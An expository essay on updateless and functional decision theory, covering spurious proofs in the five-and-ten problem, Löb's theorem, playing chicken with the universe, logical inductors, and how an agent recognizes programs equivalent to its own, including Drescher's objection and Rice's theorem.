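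Dai didn't want to discard Drescher's inference entirely. If another agent much like S is about to face the same decision, M should predict that the other agent will choose A6 if S does, and that prediction may depend on assuming that A6 looked best to both. Dai proposed using the assumption to make the prediction, then dropping it before calculating utilities. Another commenter similarly suggested that the agent could simulate a version of itself that believes A6 is best, without adopting that belief. The reply was that someone would still have to specify which inferences the agent may draw from the simulation.

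Both replies give the right answer to Drescher's puzzle, but they rely on knowing where S appears in the world. If the world program runs S′, a rewritten program with the same outputs, then replacing S with "return A6" does not change S′. A graph has the same problem unless whoever draws it connects S and S′. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even with a finished graph, it is unclear how changing one algorithm's node should affect other algorithms that correlate with it without referring to it.

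### Why false suppositions imply too much

Perhaps the agent can use logic to locate itself in the world. *Controlling Constant Programs* starts with a world written as a function of the agent's output, so the dependence is visible in the code. Substituting the agent's code for that output, without marking where it was inserted, gives a constant program in which nothing is labelled as the agent's decision. The agent then has to work out how the program's result depends on what it does.

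Nesov reads M as the probability that "if S behaves like B, then the world program behaves like Y", which suits this task. To prove such an implication, one assumes that S behaves like B and follows the consequences through the world program. The proof can pass through a direct call to S, or through S′ if arithmetic proves that the outputs match, so nobody has to mark these places beforehand.

In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true for every B when A is false. Suppose S returns "give". Then "if S returns 'refuse', the agent gets $10,000" is true, and so is "if S returns 'refuse', the agent gets nothing".

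Nesov acknowledged this and answered that M deals with the probabilities of such statements. But uncertainty reduces the problem without removing it. If the agent is 95% sure that it won't return Z, then "if Z, then history E" has a probability of at least 0.95 for every E. With two possible histories, the probabilities of the two implications add up to 1.95, whereas M's probabilities for a given output must add up to 1. The more confident the agent is about what it will do, the less the implications' probabilities depend on what the alternatives would lead to.

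Some of Dai's successors therefore dropped probabilities for a while and studied agents that act on proofs. This approach, a variant of UDT that replaces M with first-order logic, became known as *ambient decision theory*. These agents can't handle a world with real uncertainty, but they make it possible to state the problem with impossible suppositions exactly.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a proof-based agent that cares only about money but, given a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, takes the $5.

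The world program P runs S and pays the amount S returns. S has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if S returns 5, then P pays x, and if S returns 10, then P pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. This looks safe, since returning 5 is never better than returning 10.

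The argument that it isn't safe uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "φ is provable" in some system such as Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. This is surprising because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for every sentence φ. In fact, it can prove this only for the sentences that it proves anyway.

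Now let φ be the sentence "if S returns 5, then P pays 5, and if S returns 10, then P pays 0".

1. Suppose φ is provable. Given enough time, S will find a proof with x greater than y, so S returns 5.
2. P then pays 5, which makes the first half of φ true.
3. S doesn't return 10, so the second half of φ has a false antecedent and is also true.
4. So if φ is provable, φ is true. The argument uses only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so arithmetic can prove it too.
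5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves φ.
6. S finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it is mathematically valid. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and the proof is correct because the agent takes the $5. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, since a longer search lets it find the proof. The argument doesn't need unlimited computing power either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources.

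Whether step 1 holds depends on how the agent is built. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument may conflate "φ is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of φ", and that an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence isn't very interesting. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 10 the default and 5 the response to a proof. Step 1 holds for their agent because it responds to any proof with x greater than y. An agent that treats the options alike and acts on the first proofs it finds might find a genuine proof before the spurious one, so step 1 needs a further premise in that case.

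*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies that premise. The agent must know enough about its search order to prove that the search will reach a proof of "S returns 10 → P pays 0", if one exists, before any proof that assigns the $10 another value. Without some such restriction, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The problem therefore affects only proof-based agents with this kind of self-knowledge, but an agent with its own source code can often work out how it searches.

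### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

Nesov suggested a repair called playing chicken with the universe. The agent first searches for a proof in arithmetic of "S does not return a" for each action a. If it finds one, it immediately returns a.

Vladimir Slepnev worked this out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. The agent can use it to learn whether a proof exists, by asking about a program that searches for one. After the chicken step, the agent finds for each action a utility that arithmetic proves would follow, and takes the action with the highest. (If some action has no provable utility, its instructions are to "break down and cry".)

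Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. Arithmetic proves from the world program alone that the agent S gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. Suppose arithmetic also proved a silly implication, such as "if S takes one box, it gets $42". The two implications about taking one box would together prove that S doesn't take one box. But the chicken step would then make S take one box, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If arithmetic proves only truths, it can't prove the silly implication. S therefore finds only the sensible implications and takes one box.

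The rule works by preventing arithmetic from proving in advance what the agent won't do. Benson-Tilsen remarks that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. No computer can run a halting oracle, and an agent without one has to stop searching for proofs at some maximum length. Slepnev objected that this limit is an arbitrary constant that isn't part of the problem.

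Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets a similar effect without an explicit chicken step. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If arithmetic proved that S wouldn't take some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take a, or some other action that provably leads to the best outcome. If it took a, arithmetic would have proved something false, and if it took the other action, the proof would do no harm. Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this is unavoidable for agents of this simple type that know their search order. For each action, the first utility that the agent tries to prove must be at least as high as the utility of any possible outcome. Otherwise there is some world in which a spurious proof costs it money.

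Playing chicken protects only the agent's reasoning about itself. Suppose the same procedure is used to find the best option for a program that always returns "Low", where "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove in arithmetic that this program never returns "Med", and therefore also that if it returns "Med", it gets 3. If the procedure considers "Med" before "High", it reports "Med" as the best option. M constantly has to reason about other people's programs, and there it lacks this protection.

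Playing chicken can also mislead the agent about itself. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the second always yields moderate utility. The first yields the most utility, unless arithmetic proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields the least. If the agent took the first action, no such proof could exist, so it would get the most utility, but an agent that plays chicken takes the second action.

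Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that it proves "the agent doesn't take the first action" and that the chicken step then makes the agent take it. Using Löb's theorem, one can show that this is the only case in which arithmetic leaves open that the agent takes the first action. The first action has the lowest payoff in that case, so arithmetic proves that the first action has the lowest payoff. The agent avoids an impossible supposition but considers a very strange one instead, in which it takes the first action only because arithmetic has proved a false statement.

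Others have tried to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Three assumptions produce Löb's theorem here: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes every theorem of the logic. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the result. An agent that used one of them might escape the derivation above, but a false antecedent would still imply everything as long as "if" kept its usual logical meaning. Such an implication is worthless with or without Löb's theorem, which explains only how the agent comes to act on it.

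### Preferring the shortest proof

The good proof in the five-and-ten problem seems more direct than the spurious one. To show that taking the $10 pays $10, one reads a line or two of the world program, while the spurious proof goes through Löb's theorem. Perhaps the agent should look for short proofs first.

In the original problem this works, as Demski and Garrabrant confirm. But the length of the good proof depends on how complicated the world is, much more than the length of the spurious proof does. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), imagines a world program that runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The good proof has to include the whole calculation. The spurious proof, which shows that the agent will take the $5, doesn't involve that part of the program, so with enough padding it is the shorter one. If the world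 paid nothing at the end of the calculation, the agent might even make the right choice for the spurious reason.

The same post gives a more alarming example, in which the agent relies on a separate program for proofs and acts on a proof only after checking that it is valid. The supplier looks only for proofs that taking the $5 is best. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes the claim trivially true, as before. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so the supplier finds it. Checking that an argument is valid therefore doesn't protect an agent from whoever selects the arguments. This matters for M, which also has to choose which arguments to look for.

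A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a finer test, which calls "if A then B" silly if the most economical way to prove it is to refute A or to prove B outright. The reply was that proof lengths depend on the formal system, so one can set a new trap by altering the system to make some proofs longer and others shorter. The commenter also suggested trusting implications that are provable without looking at the agent's code. This is a reasonable sufficient condition, but it assumes that somebody has already separated the agent from the rest of the world program. An agent that has to find its own copies doesn't receive the program in that form.

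Proof length might at least indicate which of two impossible suppositions is more sensible. Suppose Omega bases its coin toss on whether the millionth digit of pi is even, and the digit is odd. Omega still has to decide what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. One proposal was to believe whichever of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" has the shorter proof. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both implications also have short proofs, and the comparison may depend more on pi than on the agent.

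Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that an implication describes a genuine consequence when its proof is much shorter than any refutation of its antecedent. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.

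Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Then arithmetic is consistent, and it proves that action 1 leads to 10, since the agent would otherwise have taken action 2. Arithmetic can prove that this proof exists, so it can prove that the agent takes action 1, that the agent gets 10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

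Arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1, so no proof of any length refutes the supposition that it does. Under Garrabrant's conjecture, 0 is therefore the genuine consequence of action 1. Yet arithmetic is consistent, and most people would say that action 1 would have yielded 10. According to the post, the error is inferring from the agent's taking action 1 that its proof search succeeded. This is reasoning backwards from a choice to its cause, the same mistake as in "I chose A6, so it must be worth at least 7". Pearl's method blocks this inference by cutting the arrows into the choice, but there is no agreed counterpart for mathematical facts.

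### Conditioning on what almost never happens

Unlike the probability of a logical implication, the conditional probability of getting $10 given that S takes the $10 doesn't rise merely because the agent is unlikely to take it. This conditional probability is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that S takes the $10, so it is undefined (0 divided by 0) if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10.

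Giving an action a small probability avoids division by zero, but the resulting estimate can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, which has many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left for this reason, its reasoning has gone wrong, because the right path might be better.

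Logical inductors, the betting markets that assign prices to sentences, have a version of this problem. Suppose shares in "S takes the $10" cost a tenth of a cent. Shares in "S takes the $10 and gets $10" should cost the same, but the market prices them at a hundredth of a cent. The implied chance of getting the money after taking the $10 is only 10%, so the agent takes the $5. Both kinds of share are then worthless, so a trader who noticed the mistake makes no profit from it, and nothing pushes the price toward its correct value.

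*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this can go on indefinitely. It constructs a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are void if their condition turns out to be false. The trader's purchases keep the estimated value of taking the $5 accurate and push the estimated value of taking the $10 below it. The agent keeps taking the $5, so the contracts conditional on taking the $5 pay out correctly and those conditional on taking the $10 are always void. The trader therefore never loses money and can repeat this in every round. The resulting prices still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, which constrains only mistakes that a trader could profit from.

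A commenter on the post noted that the five-and-ten problem itself can be fixed easily by requiring the prices to respect every implication the agent has already proved, including "if S takes the $10, it gets $10". But an agent that could prove what follows from each action wouldn't need an inductor. Another commenter proposed adding traders who keep the price of every action above some minimum. That doesn't help either, because the misleading contracts lose money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes.

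One could use ε-exploration, which makes the agent take each action with some small probability ε, according to a rule it can't predict. The agent then learns that the $10 bill is worth $10, and in the long run takes it nearly every time. But for an agent that makes many decisions, some of them dangerous, occasionally trying every action may be disastrous.

Exploration has another flaw that matters for logical correlation, which is that it teaches the agent what happens when it acts *unexpectedly*. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random theft may go well because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing won't be hired, because the interviewer sees the policy in the code. An applicant who learned only from random thefts would conclude that stealing is worthwhile.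 Similarly, *Two Major Obstacles* describes an agent that gets more for taking 10 than for taking 5, and a much larger reward if a predictor with the same beliefs expects it to take 5. The agent's random choices don't change the prediction, so it learns to take 10 and misses the larger reward.

Slepnev made a related point about adding randomness to proof-based agents. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent twice, once to predict its choice and once to act. If each run has its own source of randomness, a random choice in one gives the agent no information about the other, and the agent reasons much as it would under causal decision theory. If the runs share a source, the agent can learn the connection, but only because whoever wrote the problem has already told it where its copies are.

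### Do these suppositions make sense at all?

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, is a close relative of UDT. It evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's decision function returns it, and they accept that this may mean supposing a mathematical falsehood. They don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they present this as the main open question for their theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks that decision theorists should avoid impossible suppositions if they can.

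Schwarz doubts that there is anything to calculate. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a larger one. They accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory works the same way, the supposition that the function recommends taking both boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

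This is the principle behind the spurious proofs, and people working on UDT discovered it for themselves. Soares and Fallenstein concede that by purely formal standards no counterpossible is "more valid" than any other. But they also give the example that if P = NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This conditional seems sensible now, and it would seem just as sensible if somebody proved that P and NP are different. People evidently evaluate some impossible suppositions without concluding that everything follows. That is a reason to look for a theory of how they do it, but the example doesn't provide one.

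Schwarz also objects that the resulting numbers wouldn't be probabilities. A reasoner who supposes that the function returns something it doesn't return will presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the reasoner is certain of two things that contradict each other. This seems less damaging to M than the first objection. Any reasoner with limited time has beliefs that conflict in ways it hasn't noticed, and logical inductors show that such beliefs can still be useful. But Yudkowsky and Soares said that an existing proof in favour of maximising expected utility carries over to their theory, and Schwarz points out that this proof requires coherent probabilities.

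A more practical question is how much else to hold fixed. Suppose the function really returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent supposes that the function returns A in the first, may it still assume B′ in the second? If not, Schwarz warns, the agent could choose an act because of the benefits of acting differently in some other problem. UDT1.1 answers this for the agent's own outputs by considering complete input-output mappings, each of which gives S's output for every input, but it doesn't specify what other programs would do.

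The replies under Schwarz's post mostly concern a different complaint, that functional decision theory's recommendations are bad. In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Refusing is rational under the theory, because people who wouldn't pay are less likely to face blackmail. One commenter argued that such cases are logically impossible if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Schwarz answered that the blackmailer was meant to be very reliable but fallible. Another defender, dxu, argued on LessWrong that a person who faces the demand may be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whose choice determines whether the demand is made. Schwarz was sure of being real, and saw no argument that the rest of what dxu said was relevant to rational choice. Neither defence includes a way to assign probabilities under an impossible supposition.

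One commenter quoted Soares's remark that all decision-making power comes from "the ability to induce contradictions". When a program compares its options and returns the best one, it makes returning any other option contradictory. If Soares is right, any deterministic agent that knows its own code normally considers impossible suppositions when it chooses, and functional decision theory merely makes them explicit.

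Schwarz's alternative is to suppose something that could have been true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some possible agents do choose A, so nothing impossible follows. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar approach for proof-based agents, which asks what the payoff would be if the world program contained a different program that returns a, rather than what would happen if S returned a. When the payoff depends only on the action, this gives the right value for every option and no spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen chose not to use it because he wanted to understand agents that can work out which other programs are copies of them, and replacing S requires already knowing everywhere it appears and whether to replace S′ too.

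## Should mathematical intuition recognise programs equivalent to the agent's own?

An agent that looks only for direct calls to its own program will lose Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses different code. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov wrote a world program in which the prediction is made by agent2, a program that always returns the same answer as the agent's but may otherwise be different. Suppose the agent substitutes each option for the call to its own program and leaves agent2 alone. Taking both boxes then adds $1,000 whatever agent2 returns, so the agent takes both. But agent2 also returns "both", so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

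A rewritten copy causes the same kind of loss in the prisoner's dilemma, where S and S′ both defect and each gets 1 instead of 3.

A commenter on Nesov's post asked what was wrong with simulating the world once for each option, replacing the call to the agent with that option. The reply pointed to agent2, a program equivalent to the agent. Nesov added that another equivalent program, agent3, could also replace the agent in the world program. The agent's own code would then not appear there, and an agent that looked only for its own code would conclude that its choice made no difference.

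People who knew the theory well disagreed at first about whether UDT handles such cases. In the discussion of *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil asked what UDT would do if the predictor ran a program T with the same source code as S. Nesov answered that UDT doesn't search for copies of the agent. He said that someone has to list them in the problem statement, and that UDT won't recognise an unlisted program even if its code is identical. AlephNeil wondered whether M could at least recognise that two programs have the same code.

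Dai sided with AlephNeil. The S in Dai's examples stands for the agent's actual source code, not for a special symbol that means "a copy of the agent". The agent knows this code, and M is supposed to account for copies, predictions and anything else logically related to it. Dai admitted not knowing how to solve the problems with the way M did this. Nesov then withdrew the first answer and agreed that finding the places where the agent has influence is part of M's job.

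Recognition also requires the agent to have a correct description of itself. A program can obtain its own source code by quining, in which it reconstructs its full text from a part that it stores. But a commenter asked how the agent could check that the result was its own code. If somebody altered the stored description and left the rest of the agent unchanged, the agent would look for copies of the wrong program. The commenter concluded that the agent couldn't detect this without an outside device to read its code back to it.

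### How sure does the agent have to be?

Mathematical intuition doesn't have to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a program is equivalent to the agent's own. Dai noted in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* that no algorithm can settle such questions for every program, so an AI must use fallible methods and allow for their errors.

Suppose S plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program that receives the same input. S believes with probability q that the other program is equivalent to it, in which case their outputs match. Otherwise the other program cooperates with probability p, whatever S returns. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects),

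cooperating is worth 3q + 3p(1 − q),

defecting is worth q + (1 + 4p)(1 − q).

The difference is 2q − (1 + p)(1 − q), so cooperating is better when

q > (1 + p)/(3 + p).

The threshold rises from 1/3 when p = 0 to 1/2 when p = 1. The table also shows what an agent should do if it is 40% sure that the other program is equivalent.

| p | Threshold for q | Cooperating, q = 0.4 | Defecting, q = 0.4 |
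|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.40 |

Oddly, this agent cooperates if an unrelated program would probably defect, and defects if an unrelated program would probably cooperate. This is because defecting gains 2 against an unrelated cooperator but only 1 against an unrelated defector, while the benefit of matching an equivalent program is the same in both cases.

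The calculation also connects recognition to the quantities r and s from the counterfactual mugging. The other program cooperates with probability r = q + p(1 − q) if S cooperates and s = p(1 − q) if S defects, so r − s = q. If M never recognises a rewritten copy, q is in effect zero and the agent always defects.

With other payoffs, even a very weak suspicion of equivalence is enough to justify cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version in which twins receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting against an unrelated program gains $1,000 whatever that program does, while mutual cooperation is worth $999,000 more than mutual defection, so S should cooperate whenever q is above 0.001. An M with fairly crude methods could do well here, as long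 as it didn't rule out equivalence altogether.

### Programs that only look equivalent

An agent that cooperates with apparent copies of itself gives other people a reason to build an agent that looks like a copy but defects. Dai raised this problem in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In his example, Omega asks two people to design an AI each, and the AIs then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. If everyone else builds AIs that cooperate, one designer can build an AI that is identical except that it defects in this game. If nobody can detect the difference, this AI does better than all the others.

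Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is to cooperate only if doing so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. If enough designers build disguised defectors, agents that follow the rule will defect against everyone, including each other. Disguised defectors have p = 0, so by the calculation above, S should cooperate as long as more than a third of the programs it might meet are really equivalent to it.

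This keeps S from cooperating too readily, but disguised defectors still have an advantage. Suppose 90% of the programs are equivalent to S and the rest are disguised defectors. S cooperates and gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, while a disguised defector gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Dai found this puzzling, because the designers who had supposedly made the wrong decision would win.

Dai's example is less puzzling if one separates S's options from its designer's. S can't get the 4.6, because if S returned "defect", every program equivalent to it would too, and S would get 1. A designer who could secretly build a different program might get the 4.6. The example is therefore a reason for M to estimate q carefully, and perhaps for some designers not to build S, but not for S to ignore programs that really are equivalent to it.

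Yudkowsky thought Dai was also relying on a correlation without acknowledging it. Dai had argued that designers in general would see the sense in making their AIs defect. That argument assumes that separate people will follow similar reasoning to the same conclusion, much as mathematicians in two distant galaxies would find the same factors of 123,456. Yudkowsky called this a logical correlation and said that an agent should include it in its calculations. But the strength of the correlation was still unclear. Dai replied that some designers would share Yudkowsky's intuition and others Dai's own, so q depends on how many people there are of each kind.

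### Where to put the equivalence

Dai and Nesov leave M to discover the equivalence. Nesov named this approach *ambient control*, because the agent controls the world "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere". In Newcomb's problem with agent2, the agent looks for a proof that the world program pays $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. Nesov calls such a statement a moral argument for taking one box. To prove it, the agent needs to know that its own program returns the same answer as agent2.

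Nesov argued that labels can even do harm. In another version of the same problem, the world program receives the agent's action as a parameter, and agent2 still makes the prediction. The problem is the same, but the notation makes it look as if the agent controls only the parameter. Nesov therefore prefers constant programs, in which nothing is labelled.

The alternative is to write the equivalence into the world program by calling S wherever the agent's choice matters. This makes the arithmetic easy to check. Most worked examples of UDT take this form, which probably misled Nesov at first. One person who proposed a formal version of this approach required the world program to refer to the agent's choices only through its argument, arguing that this made underspecified problems easier to spot.

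A commenter asked how anyone could enforce that. Suppose someone copies the agent's code, renames all its symbols, scrambles it, and runs it inside several layers of emulated computers. They then put the result into the world program along with a planet and a few billion people. To make sure that the program contains no hidden reference to the agent's choice, somebody would have to find the scrambled copy, which is the same task M would have had.

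Timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory, represent the equivalence in a causal graph. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky extended causal networks to represent computations whose results are still uncertain, and treated the decision-maker as one of them. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that the agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. The choice then determines what happens wherever that computation runs. According to a passage Drescher quoted in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), it also determines "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation".

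Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, even if it has a different design. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, both *subjunctively depend* on that function. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such connection, because making one green would leave the other pink.

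Let A be the agent's physical act and F the output of its decision function, given its beliefs and observations. Pearl's operation do(A = a) sets A to a in the graph. Causal decision theory picks the act with the highest expected utility under do(A = a), while functional decision theory uses do(F = a) instead. In the latter's graph for Newcomb's problem, F has arrows to both A and the prediction, so setting F changes both. The prediction can also depend on whether the predictor makes a mistake, so the graph allows for an imperfect predictor.

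The graph handles the smoking lesion problem well. Neither the lesion nor the cancer lies downstream of F, so the chance of cancer is the same whether F is "smoke" or "refrain". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth an extra $1,000, so the agent smokes. This is an advantage over UDT1's formula, which has no comparable rule for excluding a misleading statistic.

The disadvantage is that someone has to draw the arrow from F to a predictor that runs S′. Yudkowsky and Soares take such arrows as given, just as causal decision theory takes its causal graph as given. They acknowledge that there is a good account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but no similar account for subjunctive dependence, and they call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. They are encouraged that people often notice when somebody is predicting them and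 think sensibly about the consequences. A commenter on timeless decision theory pointed out that the agent may also have to redraw such a graph whenever it learns a new mathematical fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider avoiding the shared node by asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because the predictor predicts the agent's actual function. To get the right answer, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function would predict the replacement's behaviour instead. This requires knowing who those predictors are, which is the original problem.

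Yudkowsky criticised UDT for dividing the universe into an environment and a sealed-off agent, and expected timeless decision theory to do better. He conceded that timeless decision theory was supposed to use a general algorithm for working out logical consequences, which nobody had yet supplied. Dai replied that UDT had never assumed such a division, and guessed that the missing algorithm was the same as M. Both theories need a way to find the programs equivalent to the agent's own.

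Dai disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what the agent should do once it has recognised an equivalent program. LessWrong's entry on UDT quotes Soares's recollection that Dai doesn't endorse using causal graphs for this. Dai hoped instead for a method based on conditional probability, applied to a reasoner's uncertainty about logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar version of their own theory, but set it aside because it lacks a formal definition.

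### Drescher's objection

Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* describes a case in which an agent recognises too much. Both boxes are transparent. A predictor works out whether the agent will take only the large box if it sees $1,000,000 there. It also computes whether a very distant digit of pi is zero, which the agent gives a probability of 0.1. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of these is true.

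Suppose the agent sees the $1,000,000. If it takes one box, the digit can't be zero, and if it takes both, the digit must be zero. An agent that treats everything it can infer from its choice as a consequence of that choice will conclude that it controls a digit of pi. If it also gets a billion dollars when the digit is zero, it will take both boxes to make the digit zero.

Dai wrote this case as a world program P and showed that UDT1 avoids the mistake. When UDT1 works out what depends on its output, it ignores having seen the money. The digit then has a 0.1 probability of being zero whatever the agent does, so the billion dollars adds $100 million to the value of each option. If the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, taking one box on seeing the money is worth $100,900,100 in total, and taking both is worth $100,101,000.

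Drescher found this elegant but thought it depended on how Dai had set up the world program. P refers to S twice, once where the predictor examines the agent and once where the agent acts. Drescher questioned why the same S should appear in both places and proposed another program, P1, in which the predictor examines a constant program S1 instead. A companion program, P2, has a constant S2 that makes the opposite choice.

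The table shows the payoffs for each action S might take on seeing a full box. It leaves out the digit of pi, which doesn't matter for this objection.

| | P: predictor examines S | P1: S1 takes one box | P2: S2 takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| S takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under P, the agent should take one box. Under P1, it should take both, and under P2 its choice makes no difference because it never sees a full box. Yet all three describe the same physical events, in which a predictor examines a program, fills a box or doesn't, and an agent then chooses. P also pays the same as the version whose constant matches what S actually does. If S takes one box, that constant is S1, and P and P1 both pay $1,000,000. If S takes both, it is S2, and P and P2 both pay $1,000.

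P and P1 differ only about what would happen if S returned a value it doesn't return. P1 implies that S and S1 would then return different values, which is what a causal decision theorist believes about the agent and the predictor. Drescher agreed that P was the right program and P1 the wrong one, but objected that UDT1 doesn't explain why, so whoever writes P has already answered the question the theory was supposed to answer.

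Dai replied that S is a constant, the code of UDT1 itself. A real AI would find out which world programs it was in by checking which ones call it with the inputs it has received. In the transparent-box problem, those inputs would include its memories and Omega's explanation of the rules. Some other world programs would call it with the same inputs, for instance because a random fluctuation had briefly produced a copy of it, but these would have very little weight.

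This reply is stronger than it may look. If S is a constant and S1 has the same code, writing that code out in full makes P and P1 the same text. M takes the text as input, so it must return the same answer for both. But the reply doesn't determine which answer M should return, since M could let the output vary in both places or in only one.

Another commenter said that the world program belongs to the problem description, and that Dai had simply translated the English faithfully. Drescher answered that several programs may faithfully translate the same description yet lead to different decisions. The commenter responded that either such programs agree on the output for every combination of inputs, or the problem is underspecified. A theory that treats the world program as an opaque object would give the same answer for all equivalent versions. Drescher replied that "it's the solution that's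 underspecified here, not the problem", because the physical set-up is fully specified and the decision theory has to work out what would follow from each possible decision.

Drescher seems to have the stronger argument. The suggestion works only if the world program takes S as an input, and the commenter went on to say that Dai should have written it that way. On that reading, P1 is a different problem, in which Omega either examines somebody else or leaves the agent no choice to make. But writing the world as a function of S requires deciding in advance which parts of it vary with S. Nesov's agent2 example shows that a program can take the agent's action as input and still omit the most important dependence.

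Moving the question into M therefore answers part of the objection. Whether S1 returns the same outputs as S is a mathematical question, and it is better for the agent to investigate it than for an author to stipulate the answer. How M should use that answer is a separate question. A causal decision theorist could be certain that S1 and S agree and still hold S1's output fixed when supposing that S returns something else. The threshold calculation implicitly ruled this out by assuming that the outputs of equivalent programs would match each option S considered.

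With the conditional probabilities that Dai favours, nobody has to decide which occurrences of S vary together. If M assigns probability 1 to S and S1 agreeing, but no such certainty to either output, then conditional on S taking one box, it also assigns probability 1 to S1 taking one box. However, M inherits the problems of conditional probability, including the smoking lesion and how to evaluate options that the agent is already sure it won't take.

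M would also have to keep some facts and ignore others. To get the right answer in Drescher's case with the digit of pi, it must keep the fact that the predictor's program agrees with S and ignore the fact that the box is full, although both are facts about how a fixed program runs. In McAllister's statement of UDT1, the agent's input is one of M's arguments, so the formula doesn't prevent M from using what the agent has seen. Drescher also noticed this problem and asked how to decide which facts to treat as inputs and which to build into the world program.

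One option is for M to use only what follows from the code and ignore what the agent learned from its input. That gives the right answer here, because the agent can in principle discover the equivalence by studying the two programs. But Drescher later suggested revising P1 so that S receives the statement "S and S1 agree" as part of its input. Under this rule, the agent couldn't rely on that statement when working out what depends on its choice, and would have to establish the equivalence from the code.

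## How can one program establish that another does the same thing?

An agent has no general test for determining from the code whether S′ returns the same outputs as S. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning the inputs on which it halts and the outputs it returns. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. "Returns the same output as S for every input" is such a property, since S has it and many other programs don't.

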